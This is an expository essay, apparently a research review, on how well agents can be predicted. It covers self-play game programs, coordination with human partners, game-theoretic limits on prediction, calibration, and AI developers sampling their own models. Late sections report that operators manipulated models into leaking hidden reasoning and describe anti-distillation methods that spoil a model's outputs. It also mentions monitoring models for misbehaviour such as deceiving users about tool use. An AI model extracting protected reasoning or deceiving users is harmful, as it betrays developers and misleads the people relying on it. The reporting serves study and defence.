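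The self-model assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the network does, which the rules of the game don't specify. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how, when a simulation reaches the opponent's turn, the network supplies the prior probabilities as it does for its own side, with the roles reversed. The value estimates contain the same assumption, because the network learned them from games against itself.

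The priors matter less as the search runs longer. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) note in *BRExIt* that with unlimited computation, a tree search converges on the best response to a perfectly rational player, whoever the real opponent is.

### Why self-play wins without forecasting anyone

AlphaGo Zero's self-model correctly predicts only about half of professionals' moves, yet the program beats them easily. It can do so because Go is a two-player zero-sum game with full information, where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position.

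In a small example game, the player chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the opponent pays the player the number shown.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Top | 4 | 6 |
| Player plays Bottom | 2 | 7 |

Playing Top yields at least 4, while playing Bottom can yield as little as 2. The opponent can prevent anything better than 4 by playing Left, so the player's security value, the most it can guarantee against any opponent, is 4.

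A player who chooses Top needs no forecast. If the opponent makes a mistake and plays Right, the player gets 6 instead of 4. A correct forecast of Right would add one more point, because the player could switch to Bottom and get 7. But switching loses two points if the opponent plays Left, so it raises the expected score only if Right is more than two-thirds likely.

In chess or Go, each row would be a plan with a move for every position that could arise. There are far too many plans to write down, but one of them still guarantees the security value. That value may be only a draw, or even a loss if the opponent also plays perfectly.

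The minimax theorem extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains that each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain value whatever the opponent does, although in some games that strategy must be partly random. The paper adds that two-player zero-sum games are rare in the real world.

Self-play can find these strategies without any information about future opponents. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) explains why. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the security value.

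AlphaGo Zero's victories over people are therefore not evidence that it can predict their moves. The guarantee also holds only for perfect play, which real programs only approximate, as the ring attack on KataGo showed. A weaker opponent's departures from the self-model are usually mistakes that help the program. A stronger opponent may depart from it by finding a reply that the program underrated, and then the program does worse than it predicted.

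### When the players need each other

Now suppose that two cooks are carrying things around a narrow ring-shaped kitchen. They both receive the number shown.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Player goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Player goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

Choosing either direction outright guarantees nothing. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 5, but only a player who predicts the partner can reliably get 10. Someone who acts on forecasts that are right 80% of the time averages 8. At 30% accuracy the average drops to 3, which is worse than tossing the coin.

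Two copies of a program that learn together will settle on one direction and score 10 every time, and their self-models will then be correct. Another pair may settle on the other direction, and a player from the first pair will score 0 with a player from the second. Both pairs have found an equilibrium, but in this game an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee any points with a partner who follows a different equilibrium.

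### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The researchers used five kitchen layouts, including a ring like the one above.

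For each layout, they collected 12 to 17 games between pairs of people and split them in half. They trained one network to imitate the players in the first half and used it as a practice partner for a new agent. They trained a second network on the other half to stand in for a human partner in the tests. They compared the new agent with agents that had trained only with themselves or with a small population of similar agents.

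The self-play agents scored very well with each other but much worse with the stand-in. The stand-in's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the stand-in scored far more with it than the self-play agents did. The agent trained with the imitation of people came closer to that score.

The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent on all five layouts. The agent trained with a human model did better than both alternatives on three layouts and about as well as the better one on the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers removed games in which people seemed not to be cooperating. With those games included, its advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

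Many of the failures followed the pattern in the payoff table. In the ring kitchen, a self-play agent usually expected traffic to go one way during a given part of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. In another kitchen, it waited for a soup from the top pot while its human partner was filling the bottom one. People often learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller with real people than with the stand-in.

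A better model of the partner does not always help. When a planning program used the imitation network as its model and played with the stand-in, the two often got stuck repeating the same actions. The same planner did well when its model of the partner was exact.

Later work has tried to prepare agents for partners they have never met. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) studies agents that have no record of their partner's behaviour but can assume that the partner also trained to meet strangers. This shared knowledge about training takes the place of knowledge about the partner's behaviour. The 2018 paper on social conventions instead added a small amount of observed behaviour to self-play, which was enough to steer it towards the existing players' convention.

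Another approach is to train with partners that follow many different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring kitchen. Only the agent trained with the paper's full method scored significantly above the average for a person playing with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Later research supported this. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the layouts in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained several self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learned to cooperate with these copies in varied kitchens and to predict what the kitchen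 would look like one step later, which depends partly on what the partner does.

In tests with 73 people on two layouts, the new agent scored significantly higher than five other programs. It had never trained on either layout, although four of those programs had. Self-play still produced incompatible habits when the kitchens varied. In the ring kitchen, for example, some training partners tended to start moving clockwise and others anticlockwise in the same situation.

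The new agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and it was more accurate for people who scored higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled partners are easier to predict. The correlation could also arise because pairs score more when the agent predicts well, or because skilled people behave more like its training partners. The approach depends on the training population covering the ways a new partner might behave, and the researchers name the population's limited variety as its main weakness.

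### Incompatible play in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and they all reveal their moves at the same time. Nobody can easily win alone, so players have to form temporary alliances. Researchers often study a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. Its training resembles AlphaZero's, but on each turn DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among a set of promising moves instead of running a tree search.

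DORA's first test was a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. In 26 games against top human players, it scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Even so, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time. DORA was therefore stronger than top human players but not close to the perfect play that would guarantee the security value.

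In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs are equally good, the single copy should score about 14.3%. They compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, and with a program that started from human games and improved through self-play.

| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
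|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started program | 0.5% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

In three of the four pairings, including the one between two training runs of the same program, both programs scored below 14.3% when outnumbered. A difference in strength alone would not produce this result. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had probably led the programs to different equilibria. In Diplomacy, an order to support another player's attack works only if it exactly matches that attack, so a player used to one way of cooperating can fail completely among players used to another.

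The human-started program did well among SearchBots, probably because both had learned from people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) develops this idea. Its agents start from a policy that imitates records of human play, which supplied the conventions that self-play could not discover. Training penalises the agents for moving too far from that policy. Two of them achieved the highest average scores in a tournament with people.

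### A model of the opponent inside expert iteration

If the self-model is wrong, researchers can replace it, as Hernandez and colleagues do in BRExIt, a version of expert iteration. The search takes its priors from the policy network on the program's own turns, as usual, but on the opponent's turns it takes them from the opponent's actual policy or a learned model of it. The search can still give more visits to a reply that has a low probability under the model, so an error in the model does less harm than it would if the search treated the predictions as certain.

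The BRExIt experiments used Connect Four with fixed opponents and trained each version ten times per opponent for 48 hours. A BRExIt run had about a 97% chance of ending with a higher win rate than an ordinary expert iteration run when it used the opponent's true policy, and about a 90% chance when it used a learned model. In this test, predicting the opponent helped only when the search used the predictions. A third version, which learned to predict the opponent but did not use the predictions in its search, did worse than ordinary expert iteration.

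The method needs a lot of access to the opponent. Using the true policy means querying the opponent for its move probabilities in positions that occur only in the search. The learned version doesn't need this, but it still needs a fixed opponent that will play as many training games as required. It can learn from the opponent's moves alone; models trained on full move probabilities predicted better, but the programs using them did not win significantly more often.

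The opponents were also weak. A plain tree search that finishes its simulated games with random moves needed fewer than 100 simulations per move to beat either of them 80% of the time. The experiment shows that modelling an accessible opponent can speed up learning, but it did not test how well the model would work for a stronger one.

### Learning the rules from experience

A predictor may be able to learn the game's rules without being given them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the game rules used in AlphaZero's search with a neural network.

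The network turns the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, it predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. It also estimates the value of each hidden state and the probability of each move there. A hidden state has to lead to accurate predictions of moves, rewards and results, but it doesn't have to describe the board.

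During search, MuZero predicts the effect of each move instead of calculating it. It still receives a list of legal moves for the real position, but deeper in the tree it relies on the network to give illegal moves almost no probability. It also has no rule for detecting the end of a game, so a simulation can continue past the end, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

A search does not need built-in rules. MuZero, which learned its own model of the game, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the exact rules even in searches about 100 times longer than those it had trained with.

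But MuZero learned from a huge amount of experience in the same environment it would later play in. Its main Atari results used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. In the board games, it still predicted its own search, so it kept an accurate self-model and unlimited labels. MuZero lacked only one of AlphaZero's advantages, and plentiful experience made up for it.

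*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that such a model is most accurate for the behaviour that produced its training data. The researchers trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three single-player tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the rewards that would follow.

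Models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies in the pole and spacecraft tasks. The errors were less noticeable in Breakout, where the test looked fewer steps ahead. A model that a weak player learns from its own experience can therefore be least reliable about the actions a stronger player would take. None of these tasks had an opponent, and MuZero's success at Go shows that the problem is not always serious. It is likely to be worse for a predictor that cannot keep gathering experience as its subject improves.

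### Options missing from the predictor's model

Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero can do without a list of legal moves deeper in the search tree because its network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in training. This is safe in chess, where those moves never occur because they are illegal. But an external opponent may have a legal option that it hasn't used yet.

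A forecaster who had never heard of castling, the chess move in which the king and a rook move together, would divide all the probability among the other moves and leave castling with zero. If the opponent then castled, the log loss would be −log 0, which is infinite, and the average loss would stay infinite no matter how many good forecasts followed. Arbital describes assigning equal probabilities to every move as guaranteed to be calibrated, but even that depends on a complete list of moves.

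Missing facts cause a different kind of error. A passenger who hasn't heard that a bridge is closed knows that the driver could turn off the main road, but considers it unlikely because the turn looks pointless. If the driver does turn, the passenger's log loss is large but finite.

Forecasters usually handle a missing option by reserving some probability for "something else". Suppose a forecaster reserves 1% and scales down the other probabilities. This adds only 0.01 to the log loss when the opponent chooses a listed move, and it limits the loss from an unlisted move to 4.61.

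The probability reserved for unlisted moves has to be close to the rate at which the opponent chooses them. If that rate is 10%, a 1% reserve adds 0.47 to the average log loss, while a 10% reserve adds 0.33. The past rate is a guide to the right reserve only if the opponent keeps choosing unlisted moves about as often.

The loss of 4.61 is for assigning 1% to "some unlisted action" without saying which. If the forecaster has to give each unlisted action its own probability and spreads the 1% evenly over a million of them, the loss is 18.4 when one of them happens.

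Carroll and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used their self-play agents to predict people. The agents were often confident and wrong, so the researchers raised any probability below 0.001 for the person's actual action to 0.001, which capped the loss at 6.9 per action. The cap made the scores usable but also made the agents look like better forecasters than they were.

Reserving probability for "something else" does not help a search plan its reply, because the search cannot follow a branch without a specific next position.

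The same gap undermines the security value, even though that argument didn't depend on predicting the opponent. Suppose the opponent in the first payoff table has a third option the player doesn't know about.

| | Left | Right | Unknown option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 6 | −5 |
| Bottom | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The player still believes that Top guarantees 4, but playing Top can now lose 5. The safe choice is Bottom, which guarantees 2. To find it, the player would need to know the numbers in the third column, not just that the column exists.

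## Opponents that gain from being hard to predict

Most of the players in the experiments so far had nothing to gain from surprising their predictors. Stockfish's best move is just as good when its opponent expects it. In chess or Go, a perfect player could publish its complete plan in advance and still get its security value. An imperfect player can lose because it is predictable, as KataGo did against adversaries that could query it, but KataGo's training did not reward it for making its moves hard to predict.

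A poker player's bluff works only if the opponent fails to recognise it. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent can fold, or pay $100 to call and gain $200 if the bet is a bluff. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling gains an average of 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0, the same as folding. So an opponent who knows exactly how often the player bluffs still can't profit from it. If half of the bets were bluffs, the opponent could gain an average of $50 by always calling. The bettor therefore has a reason to mix bluffs and strong hands in the right proportion, and to give no clue about which bets are bluffs.

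### Matching pennies

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The matcher wins $1 from the other player if the sides are the same and loses $1 if they differ. The matcher wins by guessing the opponent's choice correctly, so its win rate equals its move-match accuracy.

An opponent that tosses a fair coin holds every predictor to an average accuracy of 50%, however intelligent the predictor is. The best forecast is 50% for each side, which has a log loss of 0.693 per round. An opponent that shows heads 60% of the time can be exploited, since a matcher that always shows heads wins 60% of the rounds and gains an average of 20 cents per round.

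Accuracy can even fall to zero if the predictor is a program that uses no randomness and the opponent has a copy of it. The opponent runs the copy, sees the guess and shows the other side. More experience does not help the predictor, because the opponent can run the updated program too.

The economist John Nachbar points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996) that such an opponent exists for every rule that forecasts probabilities. The opponent shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of 50% or less, and tails otherwise. The rule therefore never gives the side that comes up a probability above 50%, so its log loss is at least 0.693 in every round. Always forecasting 50% gives a loss of exactly 0.693 against any opponent, which is the best any rule can guarantee.

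A matcher can protect its accuracy by tossing its own fair coin to make each choice. It will then win half the rounds on average, even against an opponent that has a copy of its program but can't see the coin.

### When a player can learn to predict its opponent

Few opponents randomize perfectly or have a copy of the predictor's program. A predictor might learn from experience to predict the others. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied when such learning works. Nachbar's paper builds on theirs.

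Kalai and Lehrer studied two players who repeat the same game indefinitely. A strategy gives a probability for each action after every possible history of play. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the opponent might be using and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. Kalai and Lehrer proved that a player's forecasts become accurate if its prior gives some weight, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. This condition is called a grain of truth, though a slightly weaker one is enough for the proof.

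The main idea takes only a few lines. Suppose the prior gives weight w to the opponent's true strategy. The probability that the player assigns to any sequence of moves is then at least w times the probability under the true strategy. Taking logarithms gives

total log loss ≤ log loss of someone who knows the true strategy + log(1/w).

If w is one in a million, the extra loss is at most 13.8 over the entire game, even if it never ends. In a game with two actions, the expected number of rounds in which the player's forecast is off by ten percentage points or more is therefore below 700.

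When an opponent randomizes its moves, an accurate forecast matches the opponent's probabilities. For example, a player facing an opponent that chooses between two moves by tossing a coin learns to give each move a 50% chance. This accuracy extends only to situations that arise in play, so the player can remain wrong about how the opponent would answer a move that nobody makes.

Kalai and Lehrer also showed that if both players learn to predict each other and always choose a best response to their forecasts, their play comes to resemble an equilibrium.

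### Why the right beliefs are hard to arrange

No prior can make a player's forecasts accurate against every possible strategy, because one of those strategies always does the opposite of what the player expects. So a player has to concentrate on a smaller set. Nachbar asked whether a set could be small enough for both players to learn and still contain the strategies they would want to use.

His example is a set of three strategies for matching pennies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every round. A player who gives weight to all three can learn to predict any of them. But the player's best response is outside the set, because after the first round the matcher should keep showing the side the opponent showed first, and the other player should keep showing the opposite side.

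If both players do this, one of them is always fooled. Suppose both show heads in the first round. The matcher keeps showing heads, and the other player switches permanently to tails. The matcher has now seen both sides, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so it forecasts a fair coin toss from then on. But the other player keeps showing tails, so the matcher loses every round after the first.

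Adding these cleverer strategies to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best responses then become even more complicated. Nachbar proved this for every "neutral" set, which roughly means one that doesn't favour a particular equilibrium in advance. A neutral set uses the same criteria for both players, ignores payoffs, and includes trivial variants of its strategies, such as one with heads and tails swapped. It also includes a deterministic version of every strategy that randomises. In matching pennies, no beliefs allow both players to predict every strategy in such a set and also have a best response inside it. The same is true of many other games, though in some only if the players care mainly about the near future.

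The proof starts with any strategy in the matcher's set that doesn't randomise. Swapping heads and tails in this strategy gives a second strategy that beats it in every round and is in the opponent's set by neutrality. If the matcher can learn to predict every strategy in the opponent's set, it will eventually predict these losses and could do better by changing its play, so the original strategy can't be a best response. Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, because a strategy that randomises is a best response only when each option it mixes is also one.

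Nachbar adds that he has shown only that choosing beliefs cautiously cannot rule out failure, not that failure is inevitable or even likely. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), he extended the result to more general conditions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. So the obstacle does not always apply when both players benefit from being understood, as the two cooks in the ring kitchen did.

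### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Nachbar's theorem places conditions on what players believe. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) showed that prediction can fail whatever the players believe if the players' payoffs are private.

In their example, two people play matching pennies for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

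In the theorem, a small random amount is added to each payoff once, before the first round. Each player learns only their own payoffs, but both know the distribution of the random amounts and see every move. Both always choose the best plan given their forecasts, and they can use any learning rule based on the moves they have seen. If the random amounts are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, even approximately.

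For players who care only about the current round, the argument has three steps.

1. Suppose both players forecast well and neither randomises. Each then knows what the other will do, but one of them is about to lose and would do better by switching. So at least one player must be randomising.
2. A player who always takes the better option randomises only when the two options are exactly equal. Suppose B gets 1 when the coins differ and −1 when they match, except that showing tails against heads is worth 1.04. B's options are equal only if B's forecast of heads is 2/4.04, or about 49.505%. At a forecast of 50%, tails is worth 0.02 and heads is worth 0, so B shows tails for certain.
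3. The history of play fixes B's forecast, and there are only finitely many possible histories before any given round. The chance that randomly drawn payoffs exactly fit one of those forecasts is zero.

So in every round, at least one player makes a bad forecast. Players who plan ahead could follow more complicated strategies, and the proof for them is much longer. It shows that good forecasts would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs that occur with probability zero.

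The result depends heavily on the players always taking the better option, however small its advantage. In the second step, B could toss a fair coin and give up only 0.01 per round, and A's forecast of 50% would then be correct. The failure also comes from feedback, because each player acts on its forecast and the other sees the action and adjusts. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. A forecaster who only watches does not set off this feedback, but it also gains nothing in the game from its forecasts.

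### Reflective oracles

Later researchers found a large set of strategies that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. Such a set is hard to find because each player's best strategy depends on a forecast of the other's, which depends on a forecast of the first player's. An ordinary program can't always resolve this circularity, since another program could run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

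A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the oracle itself. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it is more likely to show heads than tails, then show tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A fixed answer would always be false, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. Heads and tails are then equally likely, and neither answer favours the less likely side. Similarly, two players who reason about each other through the oracle can end up randomising even though neither had to.

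*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this device to define a set that contains both the players' best responses and every strategy an ordinary program can carry out. It describes the solution as purely theoretical. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the earlier paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one.

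In this version, players who know the game and update by Bayes' rule converge to an approximate equilibrium. Players who don't know the game can also converge if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to their belief in it, and acting as if it were true. A program can approximate these strategies to any accuracy, but it can never compute how close its approximation is.

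The players also all consult the same oracle, so they agree before the game starts on how to settle circular predictions. An external opponent may not share this knowledge.

### Players of different intelligence

None of these theorems compares players of different intelligence. Kalai and Lehrer, Nachbar in his main theorem, and Foster and Young all assume players who can calculate without limit. Nachbar leaves players with limited computing power largely to other work. Foster and Young's result is about a failure of prediction between equally intelligent players, so it is not evidence that greater intelligence makes an agent harder to predict.

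Kalai and Lehrer's theorem gives a weaker predictor no assurance either, because a player can update its beliefs only by working out what each candidate strategy would do next. A person could assign some probability to their opponent playing exactly as Deep Blue does, but would have to run Deep Blue to predict its next move.

A difference in computing power could matter most when the opponent's strategy is to do the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. To do this, the opponent must compute the forecast in time, which is easier when the predictor has less computing power. The opponent also needs the predictor's program or a good model of it, so a weaker predictor can defend itself by randomising or by keeping its method secret.

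### Calibration against any opponent

A forecaster that randomises can stay calibrated even against an opponent that tries to prevent it. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the sequence of events. Any forecaster that can't randomise will fail on some sequence, but one that can randomise can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result couldn't be true.

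In Hart's short proof, a rainmaker decides each day whether it will rain, and a forecaster announces a probability. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could announce the true probability, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. The rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to the average gap between forecasts and frequencies of rain. Chance would add at most ½√(N/T) on average over T days, which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³. So 1,000 days are enough for an average gap of at most 10 percentage points, and a million days for 1 point.

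This shows that the forecaster has a good reply to each rainmaker. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them. The rainmaker can know the forecaster's method and every past forecast, but has to choose the weather before seeing that day's random draw.

Researchers are still improving this guarantee. Under Hart's bound, the total gap over T days can grow in proportion to T^(2/3), and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) proves a bound that grows more slowly.

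A calibrated forecast may give very little information about the opponent, as with the forecast of 5% for each of Deep Blue's 20 possible moves. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, divide a forecaster's average squared error into miscalibration and the variation in outcomes among days that received the same forecast. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% has no miscalibration but still has an average squared error of 0.25.

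Only a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones can reduce this variation, and randomising the forecasts doesn't guarantee a reduction. In matching pennies, the log losses for heads and for tails add to at least 1.386, whatever the forecast. An opponent who knows the forecaster's method can choose the side with the higher average loss, which is at least 0.693.

The theory is more useful to a forecaster who already knows something about the opponent. Hart explains that one can take any other forecaster's predictions and, in the long run, remove the part of their squared error that comes from miscalibration, while keeping the information in them. That information still has to come from knowledge of the opponent.

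### Teachers that withhold or spoil their outputs

AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models hard to learn from. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

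One defence is to reduce the number of labels. Later that year, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. That would reduce 16 million exchanges to between 160,000 and 1.6 million.

Another defence is to withhold the most useful part of each label. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI hides the exact text of this reasoning from users. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had manipulated its models into reproducing the hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database.

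OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes further countermeasures. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract the model's reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One countermeasure checks for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. Another deletes the reasoning that followed a message if the user later edits that message. O'Shei objects that users pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

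OpenAI also found that students that learned from exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than students that learned from summaries. In the chess experiments, leaving out Stockfish's values made the networks much weaker players but only slightly less accurate at predicting its moves. Withholding a model's reasoning may likewise do more to prevent others from copying its skill than from predicting its answers. OpenAI's comparison didn't test this, because it measured only the students' skill.

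A teacher can also spoil its outputs on purpose. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method that changes how a language model chooses each token, the word or word fragment it writes next.

1. Take a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student, and calculate which change to its weights would most quickly make it worse at a task such as mathematics.
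2. Make a copy of the stand-in and shift its weights slightly in that direction.
3. Before the teacher writes a token, compare the probabilities that the two stand-ins give to each possible token. Those that the worsened copy favours get a higher score.
4. Combine these scores with the teacher's own probabilities, and draw the next token from the result.

As a formula, the teacher chooses token x with a probability proportional to

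exp(log p(x)/τ + λΔ(x)),

where p(x) is the teacher's original probability, τ is the temperature, Δ(x) is the score from step 3 and λ sets the strength of the spoiling. The method works because training on a token shifts a student's weights to make that token more probable, and the score identifies tokens for which this shift also harms the student.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, their probabilities become about 36% and 64%. A token to which the teacher gives almost no probability would remain unlikely, which limits the damage to the teacher's own answers.

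Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The stand-in and the student each had about 3 billion parameters but came from different model families, so the method did not depend on knowing the student's design. The teacher could still get about 70% of answers right while its outputs made the student worse than it had been without distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, harmed the student as much only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%.

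Hiding therefore has a drawback here that it does not have in matching pennies, where a fair coin toss is the best strategy. The spoiling is also sometimes easy to see. In one example at 70% accuracy, the teacher wrote unrelated words and said it was not designed to help with sales calculations, then solved the problem correctly. In a milder example at 82% accuracy, its reasoning looked almost normal.

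The damage to the student may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defences that look effective just after distillation can fail once the student trains further with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, a student can recover because it can check its answers without the teacher. But someone predicting a particular agent can check forecasts only against that agent's choices.

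But spoiling a teacher's outputs does not necessarily make the teacher harder to predict. The student trains to predict the tokens the teacher writes, including the strange ones, so it could get better at predicting the teacher while getting worse at mathematics. Savani and colleagues measured only how well the student solved problems.

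## Whether an AI system smarter than its observers can be sampled

An AI system is software, so its developer can copy it, run the copies on chosen inputs and record what they do, which nobody can do with a human rival. A smarter AI system may therefore be an external opponent that its developer can query almost as freely as researchers queried KataGo. This is a good reply to the claim that forecasters would have no samples of a smarter agent, though it is much stronger for some forecasts than for others.

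### What a developer can record

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that source code determines how an AI agent behaves, so others can sometimes predict the agent by running a copy. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) adds that people can run many copies of an AI and erase its memory. A human rival who hears a question twice may remember the first answer, but a developer can put the question to a thousand fresh copies and count the answers. The developer can also ask the copies about situations that have never arisen. The counts estimate the probability of each answer, much as AlphaGo Zero's search gives a weight to every move. They don't show which answer the original will give next if that answer depends on randomness the copies don't share.

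Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its own models, including tests and training runs. A single transcript can contain many choices, so these transcripts may hold more labels than AlphaGo Zero's first run produced. Developers can also record what happens inside a model. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses such recordings to forecast a model's answer before the model starts writing it.

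Labels can matter more than the forecaster's intelligence. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) studied small language models that reason in writing before they answer. A forecaster had to predict, from one such piece of reasoning, how likely the model was to give the same answer again and how much its answer depended on each part of the question. The researchers got the labels by running the model ten times on each question and ten times on each version with a part removed.

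Their forecaster was a copy of the model itself, trained further on these labels. They compared it with two much stronger models that read the same reasoning but had not been trained on any labels. The table gives the rank correlation between forecasts and results for a target model with 2 billion parameters.

| Forecaster | Effect of removing part of the question | Chance of repeating the answer |
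|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on labels | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no labels | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, no labels | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The forecaster's resemblance to its target may also have helped. For a larger target model, a forecaster that started from the target's own weights reached 0.723 on the first task, while one with the same design but random starting weights reached 0.534. But the second forecaster also started with no knowledge of language, so the difference overstates the value of resemblance. A fairer test would compare the first forecaster with one that started from the weights of an unrelated language model.

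The labels also had to come from questions similar to those in the test. A forecaster trained on two sets of questions and tested on a third, made up of logic puzzles, had a correlation of 0.005 for repeated answers. After some training on labels from the puzzles, the correlation rose to 0.438.

### Successors that do not exist yet

Nobody can copy a system before it exists, so early forecasts have to rely on its predecessors, which carry some information about it. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared the responses of 32 models from six families to the same 10,000 prompts. Models from the same family gave similar responses, and the families became more alike over time.

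Once the successor exists, its developer can sample it before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers treated the rate of each kind as a forecast of its rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

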